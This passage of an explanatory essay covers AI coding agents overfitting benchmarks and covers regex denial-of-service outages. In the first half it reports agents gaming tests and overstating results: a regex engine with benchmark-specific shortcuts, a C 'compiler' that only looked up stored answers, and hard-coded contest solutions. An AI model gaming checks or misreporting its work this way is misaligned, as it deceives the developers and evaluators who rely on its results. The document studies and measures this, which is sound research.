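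With the correction, announcing the holdout looks more effective. After the announcement, FRE was 1.5 times slower on the tests the agent knew and 2.4 times slower on the others, a ratio of 1.6. Before the announcement, the ratio was about 6.7 if the same correction applies to the earlier version, excluding the tests that never finished.

Luu let the agent continue for a few hours, and it reported that FRE was 1.28 times faster than the Rust crate. Another minute of checking turned up several more shortcuts. For the pattern `(?s)^(.*)$`, FRE returned the number of matches without reading the text. The `(?s)` lets the full stop match line breaks as well, so on ordinary text the pattern always produces one match that covers everything. The correct count passed rebar's check, but the time no longer measured a search. In another case, FRE searched many lines at once when it was supposed to start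 a new search on each line.

Shortcuts like these can raise an average noticeably. If one test in a suite of 100 becomes a million times faster, the geometric mean rises by 15 per cent.

Luu fixed this second set of problems too, and FRE was again slower than the Rust crate. The agent then worked overnight and reported that FRE was ahead again, but Luu did not check this result.

| Agent's figure on rebar | After Luu's corrections |
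|---|---|
| 1.4 times faster | 1.5 times slower |
| 1.28 times faster | 1.4 times slower |
| 1.5 times faster | not checked |

By the corrected figures, the few hours of work between the first two rows made FRE about 7 per cent faster.

All of this comes from one project, which Luu meant to write up in half an hour. He warns that his numbers are more likely to be wrong than usual, because he had looked at two benchmarks for a minute or two each and found a fault in both. The agent kept changing FRE, so each figure describes the engine at one moment. He also calls the comparison arguably unfair because he ran the tests on an ARM processor with special instructions that FRE uses. That gave FRE an advantage, so it cannot explain the poor results on the holdout.

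### Where FRE is faster

FRE does beat the Rust crate on some tests. Its machine-code mode can take several seconds to compile a pattern, but it does well on the holdout tests that exclude this time and repeat a search many times. In the follow-up post, Luu describes having an agent build this mode into ripgrep. Ripgrep starts with its normal matcher, compiles the pattern in the background and switches to the machine code when it is ready. Compiling uses extra processor time on short searches, but Luu minds long searches more. Over about a month on his laptop, the slowest 1 per cent of the ripgrep searches that his coding agent ran took almost a minute or longer, and the longest took nearly two hours.

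The new machine-code mode ran a few very simple long searches two to four times faster. On a representative set of searches he had held out, the gain was about 7 per cent, counting only searches where the mode should be switched on. In many other cases the mode is slower than the Rust crate. These tend to be complex patterns for which the crate has a better algorithm and FRE's compiler falls back on a naive one.

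He also had an agent tune FRE's ordinary matcher to his own past searches, and then timed it on later ones. After one round of tuning, it was 2 per cent faster than standard ripgrep. About 94 per cent of the patterns in his records occurred only once, so an agent could have gained little by fitting the engine to individual patterns. The gains are small, but they were measured on real searches, and anyone who keeps records of their own workload can run the same test.

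### How often agents fit their tests

Shetty and Jain (2025), who helped design GSO, looked for such shortcuts across many models. In GSO, agents try to match a human expert's speedup. The detector gives GPT-5 the tests, the expert's change, the agent's change and a list of criteria for telling an improvement from a trick. GPT-5 classifies each attempt several times, and the detector uses the majority result. On average, it classed 30 per cent of a model's attempts as reward hacks. Some of these failed the correctness tests, but those that passed made up 18 per cent of attempts on average, and up to 30 per cent for reasoning models such as OpenAI's o3.

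Some hacks stored the results of earlier calls, some fitted the code to the kinds of input in the tests, and some removed features. Many were too crude to reach 95 per cent of the expert's speedup, so GSO would not have counted them as successes anyway. Shetty and Jain tuned the detector by manually checking hundreds of the cases it flagged. This helps limit false alarms but does not measure how many hacks the detector missed.

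Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues (2026), in *SpecBench*, tested correctness instead of speed, on 30 programs that agents had to write almost from scratch. The smallest was a parser for the data format JSON and the largest an operating system kernel. The visible tests check one feature at a time, and the holdout tests combine the same features without adding requirements. For a database, one visible test may join two tables and another may group rows, while a holdout test does both in one query. The measure is

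gap = share of visible tests passed − share of holdout tests passed.

The agents passed nearly all the visible tests, whichever model they ran on. The gap was larger for weaker models and for larger programs. The gap's 90th percentile grew by about 27 percentage points with each tenfold increase in the length of the reference program. The largest gap was 21 points on tasks under 10,000 lines and 100 points on tasks over 25,000. But program length and the gap are only loosely related, with an R² of 0.21, so most of the variation has other causes.

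In the most extreme case that Zhao and colleagues describe, an agent was asked to write a C compiler. It ran the visible test programs through an existing compiler and stored the results in a 2,900-line table. The program it then produced only looked up answers in that table, and passed 97 per cent of the visible tests and none of the holdout tests. Earlier in the run, the agent had written a real compiler of 7,900 lines, which passed 53 per cent of the visible tests and 43 per cent of the holdout tests. The program that managed the run chose the lookup table because it scored higher on the visible tests.

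Deliberate tricks like this were rare. More often, the agents wrote each feature separately and never built the shared parts that would let the features work together. One database passed every visible test but only 35 per cent of the holdout tests. Zhao and colleagues count any positive gap as reward hacking, although they say that failures of this kind are not deliberate. Overfitting is a better name for many of them, and some may be unfinished work. The task descriptions told the agents that users would combine the features, but this did not close the gap. Luu had gone further and told his agent that a hidden score existed and was low.

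An earlier study by the same team, included as an appendix, is closer to the case of FRE because the agents optimised a numerical score for 100 steps. In 43 tasks from the benchmark KernelBench, the agents sped up small programs for graphics processors, and the team then timed the training of complete AI models that used these programs. In 73.8 per cent of the attempts, the small program ran faster by itself but did not speed up the training. On ten scheduling and packing problems from another benchmark, ALE-Bench, 46.8 per cent of the attempts improved the score on the visible cases but not on the full set.

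Longer runs made the problem worse. On KernelBench, the share of tasks with a visible gain exceeded the share with a real one by 26.4 points after 10 steps and by 57.8 points after 100. The team also had the agents check their own work for signs of reward hacking whenever the visible score improved. This lowered the rate of reward hacking on KernelBench from 78.5 to 59.1 per cent, but on ALE-Bench the rate rose from 44.1 to 64.8 per cent.

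The KernelBench figure probably overstates how often agents fitted their tests. If a small program accounts for 2 per cent of the training time and an agent really does make it twice as fast, total training time falls by only 1 per cent, which ordinary variation in the timings can hide.

In *EVILGENIE*, Gabor, Lynch and Rosenfeld (2025) found much lower rates of outright cheating. They gave three coding agents 154 hard programming-contest problems, with ten minutes for each. The agents could read and edit the test files, so cheating was easy. On the 145 problems with unambiguous tests, Claude Code hard-coded answers in 2.1 per cent of its submissions, Codex in 0.7 per cent and Gemini CLI in none. Partial solutions, such as a program that solved small inputs properly and printed 0 for all large ones, made up 20.7 per cent of Claude Code's submissions. Gabor and colleagues count these as misaligned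 behaviour but not as reward hacking.

For each problem they withheld a random 30 per cent of the tests, up to ten, and did not tell the agents. Across all 154 problems, 14 submissions passed the visible tests and failed at least one of the withheld tests. When the team read the code, they found the following:

| What was wrong | Submissions |
|---|---|
| Reward hacking | 7 |
| Partial solution that works only for some inputs | 3 |
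| Correct but too slow | 3 |
| Missed a special case | 1 |

Three other partial solutions, all from Claude Code, passed both sets of tests. GPT-5 did better than the tests when it was used as a judge to read the submitted code. On the unambiguous problems, it raised one false alarm and caught every case the team knew of. Gabor and colleagues conclude that holdout tests add little when such a judge is used. However, they had only 12 true cases for comparing judges, and they note that other researchers have had less success with judges, especially on larger programs.

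### Why the results differ

Gabor and colleagues drew their holdout tests at random from the same collection as the visible ones, so both sets tended to miss the same failures. A partial solution that passed one set had a good chance of passing the other. Luu took his holdout tests from a different project, and Zhao and colleagues wrote tests that combined what the visible tests checked separately. These two holdouts could expose failures that more tests like the visible ones would have missed.

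A C compiler that Claude Opus 4.6 wrote under human supervision illustrates the difference. Its developers used an established suite of more than 900 C programs to test it during development, and the compiler passed all of them. When Zhao and colleagues ran it on their own tests, it passed 97.8 per cent of the visible tests and 83.3 per cent of the held-out ones. Nearly all the failures occurred because the compiler accepted invalid programs. The established suite contained only valid programs, so holding out a random sample of them could not have revealed this flaw.

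Adding the missing kind of test to the visible set helps only sometimes. When Zhao and colleagues let agents see tests that combine features, the gap on one database task fell from 35 points to 9. On the C compiler task, the gap grew by 25 points, which they attribute to the difficulty of satisfying many more tests at once.

The tasks also differ. An agent that solves a contest problem correctly gains nothing by fitting the tests, but a speed score can always go higher. The FRE agent had a month to raise its score, while the EvilGenie agents had ten minutes. The kind of task can matter more than the model. Gabor and colleagues cite results from METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, in which o3 reward-hacked in 30.4 per cent of its attempts on one set of tasks and 0.7 per cent on another.

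The judge reads the code for signs of cheating, whereas a holdout test fails whenever the code fails, whatever the reason. EvilGenie counts the three correct but slow submissions as false alarms by the holdout tests, and GPT-5 rightly passed them as legitimate. But someone who needs to know whether a program will stall would want the tests to catch those submissions. The holdout tests caught them because the largest test for each problem happened to be among those withheld. If nobody had written a test that large, the slow programs would have passed everything.

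## Whether the test inputs can reveal slow code

Code can pass every test and still be very slow, even if no agent has fitted it to the tests. Most tests check that a program gives the right answer. Small inputs suit that purpose because the test's author can work out the expected answer by hand, the tests run quickly, and failures are easy to trace. But a slow method and a fast one take almost the same time on a small input.

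*Rethinking Code Performance Benchmarks for LLMs* (Le, Xu and colleagues, 2026) uses as an example a task from Enamel, a benchmark for the speed of code written by language models. The task is to find out whether any three numbers in a list add up to zero. The standard solution tries every group of three. A faster one goes through the pairs and checks whether an earlier number brings the total to zero. The longest list in Enamel's tests for this task has six numbers, so if no group adds up to zero, the standard solution takes 20 steps and the faster one takes 14. With 1,000 numbers, they would take about 166 million and half a million steps, respectively.

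### Why size may not be enough

Some programs are slow only on large inputs with a particular structure. The simplest form of quicksort, a standard sorting method, is one example. It takes the first element of the list as the pivot, compares each remaining element with it, and puts the smaller ones in one list and the larger ones in another. It then sorts both lists in the same way.

In a shuffled list, the pivot usually falls somewhere in the middle, so both new lists are much shorter than the original. In a list that is already sorted, the pivot is the smallest element. One of the new lists is then empty and the other is only one element shorter than before, so the total number of comparisons for n elements is

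(n − 1) + (n − 2) + … + 1 = n(n − 1)/2.

For a shuffled list of distinct elements, the average is 2(n + 1)H − 4n, where H = 1 + 1/2 + … + 1/n. The average grows only a little faster than n.

| List length | Comparisons, shuffled | Comparisons, already sorted | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 24 | 45 | 1.8 |
| 100 | 648 | 4,950 | 7.6 |
| 10,000 | 156,000 | 50 million | 321 |
| 1,000,000 | 25 million | 500 billion | 20,000 |

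A tester who tries only shuffled lists will find this program fast at every size. More random tests would hardly help, because even with 20 elements, only one ordering in 4.6 trillion needs the maximum number of comparisons. Yet sorted lists are common in practice, for instance when a program sorts a file that was already sorted. In *BigO(Bench)*, Chambon, Roziere and colleagues (2025) use quicksort to explain that they judge programs by the worst case because they saw no principled way to weight the inputs in an average.

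### Four benchmarks that rarely detect a speedup

Le and colleagues examined 1,538 tasks from Enamel and three similar benchmarks, EffiBench, EvalPerf and Mercury. Each task asks for one Python function and comes with two solutions, a standard one and one that is supposed to be faster. The benchmarks time a model's code against the standard solution, and the second solution shows that the task leaves room for improvement. If a benchmark's tests cannot detect a difference in speed between the two solutions, they may not reveal a model's improvements either.

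Le and colleagues ran both solutions 30 times on each benchmark's own tests. They then compared the ranks of the two sets of running times using a Mann-Whitney test at the 5 per cent significance level.

| Benchmark | Tasks | Source of the faster solution | Runs in the original benchmark | Significantly faster in 30 runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EffiBench | 1,000 | GPT-3.5 Turbo | 1 | 56 (5.6%) |
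| Enamel | 164 | human programmers | 6 | 11 (6.7%) |
| EvalPerf | 118 | human programmers | 5 | 16 (13.6%) |
| Mercury | 256 | past submissions to the exercise site LeetCode | 1 | 11 (4.3%) |
| Total | 1,538 | | | 94 (6.11%) |

At this significance level, chance alone would produce about 77 positive results among 1,538 pairs of equally fast programs. But 92 of the 94 differences were large, and chance rarely produces large differences with 30 runs. The other 1,444 tasks include any where the second solution was slower, because the test looked only for a faster one. They also include tasks where a solution ran past the 300-second limit or the second solution failed tests that the first one passed.

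Two authors read the code for 308 of these 1,444 tasks. In 99, the second solution had no meaningful speed change. Of these, 80 were rearrangements such as renamed variables, four replaced code with an equivalent built-in function, and 15 were identical to the standard solution. One Mercury solution only reorders some conditions, so the benchmark had probably labeled it faster because of noise in a single run. In the other 209 tasks, the second solution used a different algorithm or data structure that should have been faster, but the tests did not expose the difference. In one EffiBench task about strings, for example, the longest test string had ten characters.

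Le and colleagues then had language models write harder tests. One agent writes inputs meant to slow inefficient code down, another diagnoses tests that fail, and a third repairs them. For the string task, the new tests included strings of a million characters. The team tried this on 1,345 tasks, leaving out the 99 with no meaningful change. The new tests revealed a significant difference in about a quarter of the tasks, 323 when DeepSeek-V3.1 wrote them and 342 when GPT-4o did. COFFE, an earlier test generator, revealed one in 27 tasks with DeepSeek-V3.1 and in 6 with GPT-4o.

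Even the new tests revealed a speedup in fewer than half of the 209 tasks where the readers expected one (94 or 102). The readers may have expected too much of some changes, and the agents sometimes tested the wrong function or missed the inputs on which the change would matter.

### What the new tests changed for the models

The choice of tests also changed how the models compared. Le and colleagues counted the tasks on which each model's code was significantly faster than the standard solution:

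| Model | Original tests | Tests by DeepSeek-V3.1 | Tests by GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 150 | 680 | 698 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 96 | 396 | 402 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 80 | 274 | 262 |

On the original tests, all three models seem almost unable to improve on the standard code, and their scores differ by only a few percentage points. With the harder tests, Claude Sonnet 4.5 beats the standard code on about 45 per cent of tasks and Gemini 2.5 Flash on about 17 per cent. So a low score on the original tests is poor evidence that a model writes inefficient code.

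However, the new results don't show that the code is safe from inputs that would make it slow. They count only improvements, and they put a program that times out in the same category as one that is no faster than the standard. The agent that repairs tests is also told to change inputs that are likely to time out, which may remove some of the inputs that best reveal slow code.

The input size needed to reveal slow code depends on the time limit. *AlgoBench* (Song, Cai and Zhao, 2026) altered programming-contest problems so that the original solutions no longer worked, for example by allowing much larger inputs. When the maximum size was raised in steps from 2,000 to 200,000, the models' success rate fell most between 10,000 and 50,000. Many quadratic solutions begin to time out in that range, where n² rises from 100 million to 2.5 billion. A test suite with no input above 10,000 could accept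 many of them.

Song and colleagues also checked how running time grew with input size. They report that some solutions by GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.5 passed the tests but were less efficient than the problem required. It is unclear how common this was, because the numbers in their text and tables don't match.

### Inferring the worst case from measurements

How running time grows with input size can reveal a slow method before any test reaches its time limit. Chambon and colleagues automated this check for Python programs. A language model first writes a parser that splits an example input into its parts, such as a number and a list. The system enlarges these parts separately and together, in several ways, up to 3,000 times the original size. It runs the program on each input and records the time and memory used. Then it fits candidate curves to the measurements and picks the one with the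 smallest error, favoring simpler curves. Finally, it combines the results for the parts into one complexity class.

The inferred complexity class matched a human reviewer's for 84 per cent of programs on time and 82 per cent on memory. Each figure comes from 125 programs, so the margin of error is about six percentage points. When the team repeated the analysis on the same programs, the class for time stayed the same in 91.9 per cent of cases. Some classes are hard to tell apart by measurement because noise can hide the difference between them. For instance, when the input grows from 1,000 to 2,000, linear time doubles and time proportional to n log n grows by a factor of 2.2.

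Measurement can also reveal slowness that a reader of the code would miss. Chambon and colleagues give the example of a Python loop that builds a text by adding one character at a time. The loop usually takes linear time because the standard Python interpreter extends the text in place, although the code appears to copy the whole text at every step, which would take quadratic time. If the programmer adds a line that stores a second reference to the text, the interpreter has to make those copies, and the loop becomes quadratic even though the added line does no useful work.

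The system can measure only the inputs it generates, so its result is a lower bound on the true worst case. For example, adding a number to a Python set usually takes constant time, but someone who knows how Python stores numbers can choose ones that collide, which makes a series of additions take quadratic time. Chambon and colleagues note that randomly enlarged inputs will never contain such a series. The same problem arises with regexes that are slow only on rare texts.

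Chambon and colleagues tested 14 language models from 2024 and 2025, so the results are now mainly of historical interest. Llama 3.1 Nemotron-Ultra had the highest success rate at writing correct programs, at 80.0 per cent. When the program also had to match the most efficient complexity class found among human solutions, the rate was 51.8 per cent.

A stricter score required a correct program in every time-complexity class found among the human solutions, including the inefficient ones. Qwen3 32B scored highest, at 6.5 per cent. This score measures control over complexity more than the ability to write fast code, since a model can fail by giving an efficient solution where the task asks for a slow one. Later that year, *CWM* (2025) introduced an open-weights model of the same name that ranked second on the benchmark's leaderboard, both at predicting the time complexity of existing code and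 at writing code with a specified time complexity.

### Inputs written to defeat slow solutions

*HARDTESTGEN* (He, Choi and colleagues, 2025) starts from the mistakes a programmer is likely to make. For each contest problem, a language model describes several flawed solutions, such as one that tries every possibility. It predicts when each would give a wrong answer or exceed the time limit, then writes a small program that generates inputs meant to cause these failures. The method combines these "hacking" inputs with small inputs that the model writes directly and larger random ones. Up to eight human-written solutions supply the expected answers, and the method keeps a test only when these solutions agree.

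A problem from the contest site AtCoder asks for the sum of the products of all pairs in a list of up to 200,000 numbers. A program by Qwen2.5-Coder-7B multiplied every pair, which can take 20 billion steps. It passed the small tests but failed on large random ones, because the number of pairs depends on the length of the list, not the values in it.

The other problem has a row of up to 100,000 squares of different heights. A player starts on any square and moves right until the next square is higher, and the program must find the largest possible number of moves. Qwen2.5-Coder-14B wrote a program that tries every starting square. It passed with random heights because most walks end almost at once, so a full row takes about 172,000 comparisons. It timed out on a row of descending heights, where every walk continues to the end and the program needs five billion comparisons.

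To find out how often better tests change the verdict, He and colleagues compared their results with those of the contest sites' official tests. The table shows what share of the programs that passed each set of tests were actually acceptable. TACO and CodeContests are older collections of contest problems that include tests.

| Tests | Qwen2.5-Coder-7B | Qwen2.5-Coder-14B | GPT-4o | Human programmers |
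|---|---|---|---|---|
| TACO | 61.0% | 70.2% | 87.8% | 81.5% |
| CodeContests | 51.6% | 61.8% | 84.7% | 77.9% |
| Small inputs only | 42.4% | 53.1% | 80.9% | 62.7% |
| Small and random inputs | 64.7% | 73.2% | 91.2% | 76.8% |
| With hacking inputs added | 79.2% | 81.5% | 93.2% | 79.1% |

When the tests used only small inputs, more than half of the weakest model's passing programs were unacceptable. The hacking inputs helped most with this model's programs. On problems at the second of seven difficulty levels, they raised the share of passing programs that were acceptable from 53 to 95 per cent. They lowered the share of acceptable programs that passed by less than one percentage point on average. Among human-written programs, a slightly larger share of those that passed TACO's tests were acceptable, but TACO also rejected 19 per cent of the acceptable programs, compared with 7 per cent for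 the new tests.

These figures combine slow programs with wrong answers, so they do not isolate the effect on speed. However, 30.0 per cent of the models' unacceptable programs failed because they exceeded the time limit, compared with 14.9 per cent of unacceptable human programs. The official tests are also limited. If they lack an input that would make a program run too slowly, that failure is not counted here.

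### Checking the tests behind a speed claim

A speed claim is easier to judge if it comes with the size of the largest input and timings at several sizes, because one large input shows only that the program can handle that size, not how quickly its running time grows. Even then, the large inputs may all share a structure that doesn't slow the program down, as when quicksort is tested only on shuffled lists. He and colleagues' generators for the row of squares produced rising, falling and alternating heights, and a benchmark designer can add such cases with little effort. For programs with less obvious weak points, tools such as WEDGE search for inputs that slow them down.

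Repeated runs matter most when the claimed gain is small. Le and colleagues used 30 runs per solution, while EffiBench and Mercury used one, and a single run cannot separate a gain of a few per cent from noise. A single run can show that a program takes a thousand times as long as before, but even 30 runs on a list of six numbers cannot show how long the program would take on a list of a million.

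A score that leaves out timeouts can miss a stall, so readers also need to know the time limit, how many runs reached it and how the benchmark scored them.

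## What slow regexes have done in running systems

Slow regexes have taken large websites offline, and in the two best-documented cases nobody was attacking the sites. Both companies published reports describing the pattern and how the outage spread, but only Stack Overflow identified the text that triggered it. By then, researchers had been warning about such inputs for more than ten years.

### From hash tables to ReDoS

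*Denial of Service via Algorithmic Complexity Attacks* (Crosby and Wallach, 2003) showed how an attacker can overload a program by choosing inputs that force its data structures into their worst case. A hash table, for example, spreads items over many numbered slots so that a program can usually find an item in about one step. An attacker who knows how the program assigns slots can send items that all belong in the same one. The program then has to go through a growing list in that slot each time it adds an item. Adding n items this way takes up to n(n − 1)/2 comparisons, or about 50 million for 10,000 items.

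Crosby and Wallach tried the attack on a server running Bro, a program that monitors network traffic for intrusions. They sent carefully chosen packets using less bandwidth than a typical dial-up modem, and after six minutes the server was dropping as much as 71 per cent of its traffic. They proposed universal hashing as a remedy, in which the program randomly picks its rule for assigning items to slots, so an attacker cannot predict which items will collide.

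Crosby also proposed the attack on regexes in 2003, according to *The Impact of Regular Expression Denial of Service (ReDoS) in Practice* (Davis, Coghlan and colleagues, 2018). Davis and colleagues searched two databases of security flaws and found 45 ReDoS reports, the earliest from 2007. Research on ReDoS has since grown enough for Bhuiyan, Çakar and colleagues to review it in *SoK* (2024).

In 2007 Russ Cox published a comparison of backtracking with Ken Thompson's linear-time method, which was then almost forty years old. In *Regular Expression Matching*, Cox (2009) reckoned that Henry Spencer's backtracking library and its many descendants were more widely used than the Java, Perl, Python and PHP interpreters combined. The Unix search tools awk and egrep used linear-time methods, but almost everything else backtracked.

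Programmers had also come to rely on features that suit backtracking, such as backreferences, which match a repeat of earlier text. To check a backreference, an engine must track its route through the pattern. Thompson's method merges routes that reach the same state, and Davis explains that tracking them separately could take exponential space. The developers of RE2 and the Go and Rust engines therefore left backreferences out, so a program that uses them cannot simply switch to one of these engines.

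### Stack Overflow: 20,000 spaces on the home page

On 20 July 2016, Stack Overflow, a question-and-answer site for programmers, went down for 34 minutes. ADTmag's *Malformed Stack Overflow Post Chokes Regex, Crashes Site* (2016) quotes the company's report at length. The site used the pattern `^[\s\u200c]+|[\s\u200c]+$` to remove whitespace from the start and end of lines. `\s` matches any whitespace character, `\u200c` is an invisible character that `\s` does not match, and the square brackets match any one character listed inside them.

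The part after the `|` caused the outage. The report simplifies it to `\s+$`, which matches a run of whitespace at the end of the text. A line of code in a user's question contained about 20,000 whitespace characters in a row, followed by a non-whitespace character. The engine tried to match from each whitespace character in turn, as in Tim Peters's quadratic search through a long run of digits, and made about 200 million checks in all.

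Davis estimates that these checks took about 200 milliseconds. Running them once would hardly have mattered, but the post was listed on the home page, so the server repeated them for every visitor to that page. At 100 views a second, this regex would keep 20 processor cores fully busy.

An average over posts would have hidden the problem. If the regex takes a microsecond on an ordinary post and 200 milliseconds on one post in a million, the average is 1.2 microseconds, which looks harmless. But once the slow post reached the home page, it became one of the most frequent inputs on the site, and the average over posts no longer described the servers' workload.

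The site's load balancer, which distributes visitors among the servers, made the outage worse. It tested each server by requesting the home page and removed any that did not respond quickly enough, until none were left. The company believes everything except the home page would otherwise have stayed accessible, according to the part of the report reproduced in Funky Penguin's *lazy monitoring breaks stuff*.

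Engineers replaced the regex with a simple string function. They also planned to audit their other regexes and the checks on new posts, and to add a way to turn off the load balancer's test. Davis presumes that the regex had caused no trouble before this post. Tests with short texts could not have exposed the problem. When he measured the regex engine in Node.js, which runs JavaScript on servers, the slowest 250-character input caused no noticeable delay, while one of 100,000 characters took 6.5 seconds.

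### Cloudflare: a firewall rule that passed its tests

Cloudflare, which delivers and protects web traffic for a reported 20 million sites, had a 27-minute worldwide outage on 2 July 2019. Graham-Cumming, who worked at the company and had written the firewall software involved, explains what happened in *Details of the Cloudflare outage on July 2, 2019* (2019).

The firewall checks web requests against a set of rules, which then numbered 3,868. An engineer had changed a rule against cross-site scripting, an attack that plants a harmful script in a web page. The new regex was long, but the critical part behaves like `.*.*=.*`. Each `.*` matches any run of characters, so the two before the equals sign can divide the same text between them in many ways.

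Graham-Cumming counted the steps that a backtracking engine needs for `x=` followed by different numbers of x's:

| Letters x after the equals sign | Steps |
|---|---|
| 1 | 23 |
| 2 | 33 |
| 3 | 45 |
| 20 | 555 |

All four counts are for texts that match, and they fit n² + 7n + 15, so the growth is quadratic. If the text is 20 x's with no equals sign, the engine takes 4,067 steps to find that there is no match, because it tries every way of dividing the x's between the two `.*` and then does the same from each later starting point.

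Davis analysed the full pattern and found that it could be even slower. Two earlier parts of it can match the same characters as the two `.*`, so the matching time for a line of plus signs grows with at least the fourth power of its length. He measured 14 seconds for 250 plus signs. At that rate, 500 would take 16 times as long, or nearly four minutes. He thinks the traffic that day probably triggered the milder quadratic behaviour, which any long line without an equals sign would trigger.

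The tests finished at 13:37, the rule went live at 13:42, and the first alarm went off three minutes later. Processors across Cloudflare's network were running at nearly 100 per cent, and a colleague told Graham-Cumming that the company had lost 80 per cent of its traffic. Some staff at first suspected a new kind of attack. By 14:00 they had ruled out an attack and traced the problem to the firewall, but they had trouble reaching their control panel because it depended on Cloudflare services that were down. At 14:07 they switched off the firewall worldwide, and two minutes later traffic was back to normal.

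Cloudflare had followed its procedures. A colleague had approved the change, and the test suite had run the firewall on a huge collection of web requests to check that it blocked attacks and let ordinary traffic through. But the tests did not check for excessive processor use. Timing the suite would not have revealed the problem, because Cloudflare's logs show that it took no longer with the faulty rule than before.

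Cloudflare normally released software in stages, starting with its own employees and then a small share of customers. Firewall rules skipped these stages so that the company could respond quickly to new attacks. Its distribution system sent the rule to the whole network within seconds. The rule was in a trial mode that could not block anything, but the firewall still had to run the regex on live traffic to determine what the rule would have blocked.

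Some weeks earlier, engineers had mistakenly removed a protection that would have helped prevent a regex from using too much processor time. They were rewriting the firewall to use less processor time overall. An optimisation loop that timed only ordinary requests would also favour removing the protection.

Afterwards Cloudflare restored the protection and inspected all the rules by hand for similar patterns. It also planned to release rules in stages, measure each rule's performance during testing, and move to RE2 or the Rust engine, both of which guarantee a limit on running time. Measuring a rule would help only if the test requests included text that made it slow, while changing the engine would limit running time even if no test included such text.

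Small changes to the pattern would not have been a reliable fix. Adding a `?` after each `.*` makes the engine try the shortest match first, which cuts the work for `x=` followed by 20 x's from 555 steps to 11. But if the pattern must also end in a semicolon and the text has none, the engine takes 5,353 steps with or without the change.

### How many published regexes are slow

To find out how common such patterns are, Davis and colleagues downloaded more than half the modules in two large public collections of reusable code, npm for JavaScript and PyPI for Python. They extracted every regex written in the code as a fixed pattern and ran three programs that predict which patterns are slow and on what text. These predictions can be wrong, so the team tested each suggested text in the real JavaScript or Python engine, at 100 increasing lengths. They counted a regex as slow only if a match took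 more than ten seconds.

| | npm | PyPI |
|---|---|---|
| Modules examined | 375,652 | 72,750 |
| Different regexes | 349,852 | 63,352 |
| Slow regexes | 3,589 (1%) | 704 (1%) |
| Modules with a slow regex | 13,018 (3%) | 705 (1%) |

Slow regexes turned up in popular software, including the standard libraries of Python and Node.js. Some appeared in hundreds or thousands of npm modules. Regexes for email addresses, HTML, source code and browser user-agent strings were particularly likely to be slow.

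The team then fitted curves to the measured times to see how quickly they grew with the length of the text:

| Growth in time | npm | PyPI |
|---|---|---|
| Quadratic | 2,638 (74%) | 534 (76%) |
| Cubic | 535 (15%) | 107 (15%) |
| Fourth power or higher | 144 (4%) | 20 (3%) |
| Exponential | 245 (7%) | 41 (6%) |

About nine in ten slow regexes are polynomial, so the textbook example `^(a+)+$`, which is exponential, is unusual. Most polynomial regexes need texts of many hundreds or thousands of characters before anyone notices a delay. A test with a 40-character text would expose a typical exponential regex but miss almost all the polynomial ones.

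The estimate of one per cent is probably too low, because the study left out patterns that programs assemble while running and the three prediction programs did not support every regex feature. In later work covering eight languages, Davis found that up to 10 per cent of regexes can be slow. Much of the increase comes from allowing a match to begin anywhere in the text, as the regex at Stack Overflow did.

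Davis and colleagues counted slow regexes in code published before coding agents existed, so language models could write them more or less often than people did. Models learn from public code, which contains thousands of slow regexes, so there is no reason to assume that an agent's regex is safe.

### Testing live websites without stopping them

A slow regex in a library endangers a website only if the site runs it on text from outside. In *Freezing the Web*, Staicu and Pradel (2018) tested how often that happens on sites that run on Node.js, which usually handles all requests in a single thread. If one request triggers a match that takes a minute, all the other visitors have to wait, whereas a server with many threads could continue to answer them.

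Staicu and Pradel searched the 10,000 most popular npm modules and found 25 with slow regexes that nobody had reported. The search took one of the two researchers only a couple of days. For eight of the modules, they could write a web request that would trigger the slow match if a site used the module in the obvious way. They then picked, from the million most popular websites, the 2,846 that identified themselves as using Express, a widely used Node.js framework.

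The researchers needed to show that a site was vulnerable without making it unusable. In an early trial, a single request appeared to freeze a site for almost a minute. They then used five text lengths, chosen so that the match took between 0.1 and 2 seconds on their own machine. At each length they sent a crafted text and a random one and compared the response times over five measurements. They counted a site as vulnerable only if the crafted text was significantly slower at every length and the difference grew from each length to the next.

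By this measure 339 sites, or 12 per cent, were vulnerable, 241 of them because of a flaw in a single library that came with Express. The library's pattern matched a comma with optional spaces around it, much as Stack Overflow's matched spaces at the end of a line. More popular sites were no safer. The true number may have been higher, because the study tested only eight flaws and counted a site as safe if it rejected most of the long requests.

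Most of the eight patterns appeared to take quadratic time and needed inputs of 20,000 to 40,000 characters to run for a second. Two seemed to be exponential and needed fewer than 1,000 characters. None took more than 20 milliseconds on random texts of 100,000 characters, so testing with long random inputs would not have revealed the problem.

Even short delays add up. Staicu and Pradel set up a test server and used the pattern that had seemed least harmful. A crafted text of 4,000 characters took 5.73 milliseconds to process, too short to notice. But when one machine sent 1,000 requests at once with longer texts, a second machine waited up to 20 seconds for a reply to a simple request.

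### How seriously to take a ReDoS report

A library maintainer has good reasons to doubt a ReDoS report. Davis lists four conditions for an attack. The program must serve many clients, use a regex engine that can be slow, run a slow regex on text that others supply, and have no safeguard that limits how much of the server one client can use. A tool that programmers run on their own files fails the first condition, since they could only slow down their own work. A library may also contain a slow regex that no web service uses on outside text.

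Length limits rule out many other cases. Davis and colleagues point out that texts long enough to make a polynomial regex slow are often longer than any legitimate input. An email address should not be 10,000 characters long, so a program can reject one that long before it reaches the regex. They recommend such a check as easy and effective.

Many maintainers did not fix the slow regexes reported to them. Davis and colleagues wrote to the maintainers of 284 modules that had over 1,000 downloads a month and a slow regex that, on inspection, an attacker could clearly reach. They explained the flaw, gave the length of text that would cause a ten-second delay and described three ways to fix it. By the time they published, 48 modules (17 per cent) had a fix, including the web framework Django and the database MongoDB. Staicu and Pradel did better, as 14 of the 25 modules they reported had a fix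 after several months. Some of the other developers were still working on a fix, and some left it to the community. A missing fix may mean that the maintainer rejected the report or that nobody had time.

The outages are the best evidence that text can trigger a slow regex without an attacker sending it. A badly formatted question caused Stack Overflow's outage, and ordinary web traffic caused Cloudflare's. Both regexes took polynomial time in the worst case, and a length limit would have been harder to set than for an email address, because programmers' code posts and web requests can both be long.

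In June 2016, a user of the text editor Atom found that pressing Enter could freeze the editor for 30 minutes. Atom used a regex to decide how far to indent the new line. The regex could take exponential time on a line of Go code that contained many function calls and did not end in a closing parenthesis, and such lines are normal in Go. Atom runs on the user's own computer, so the freeze did not take down a service.

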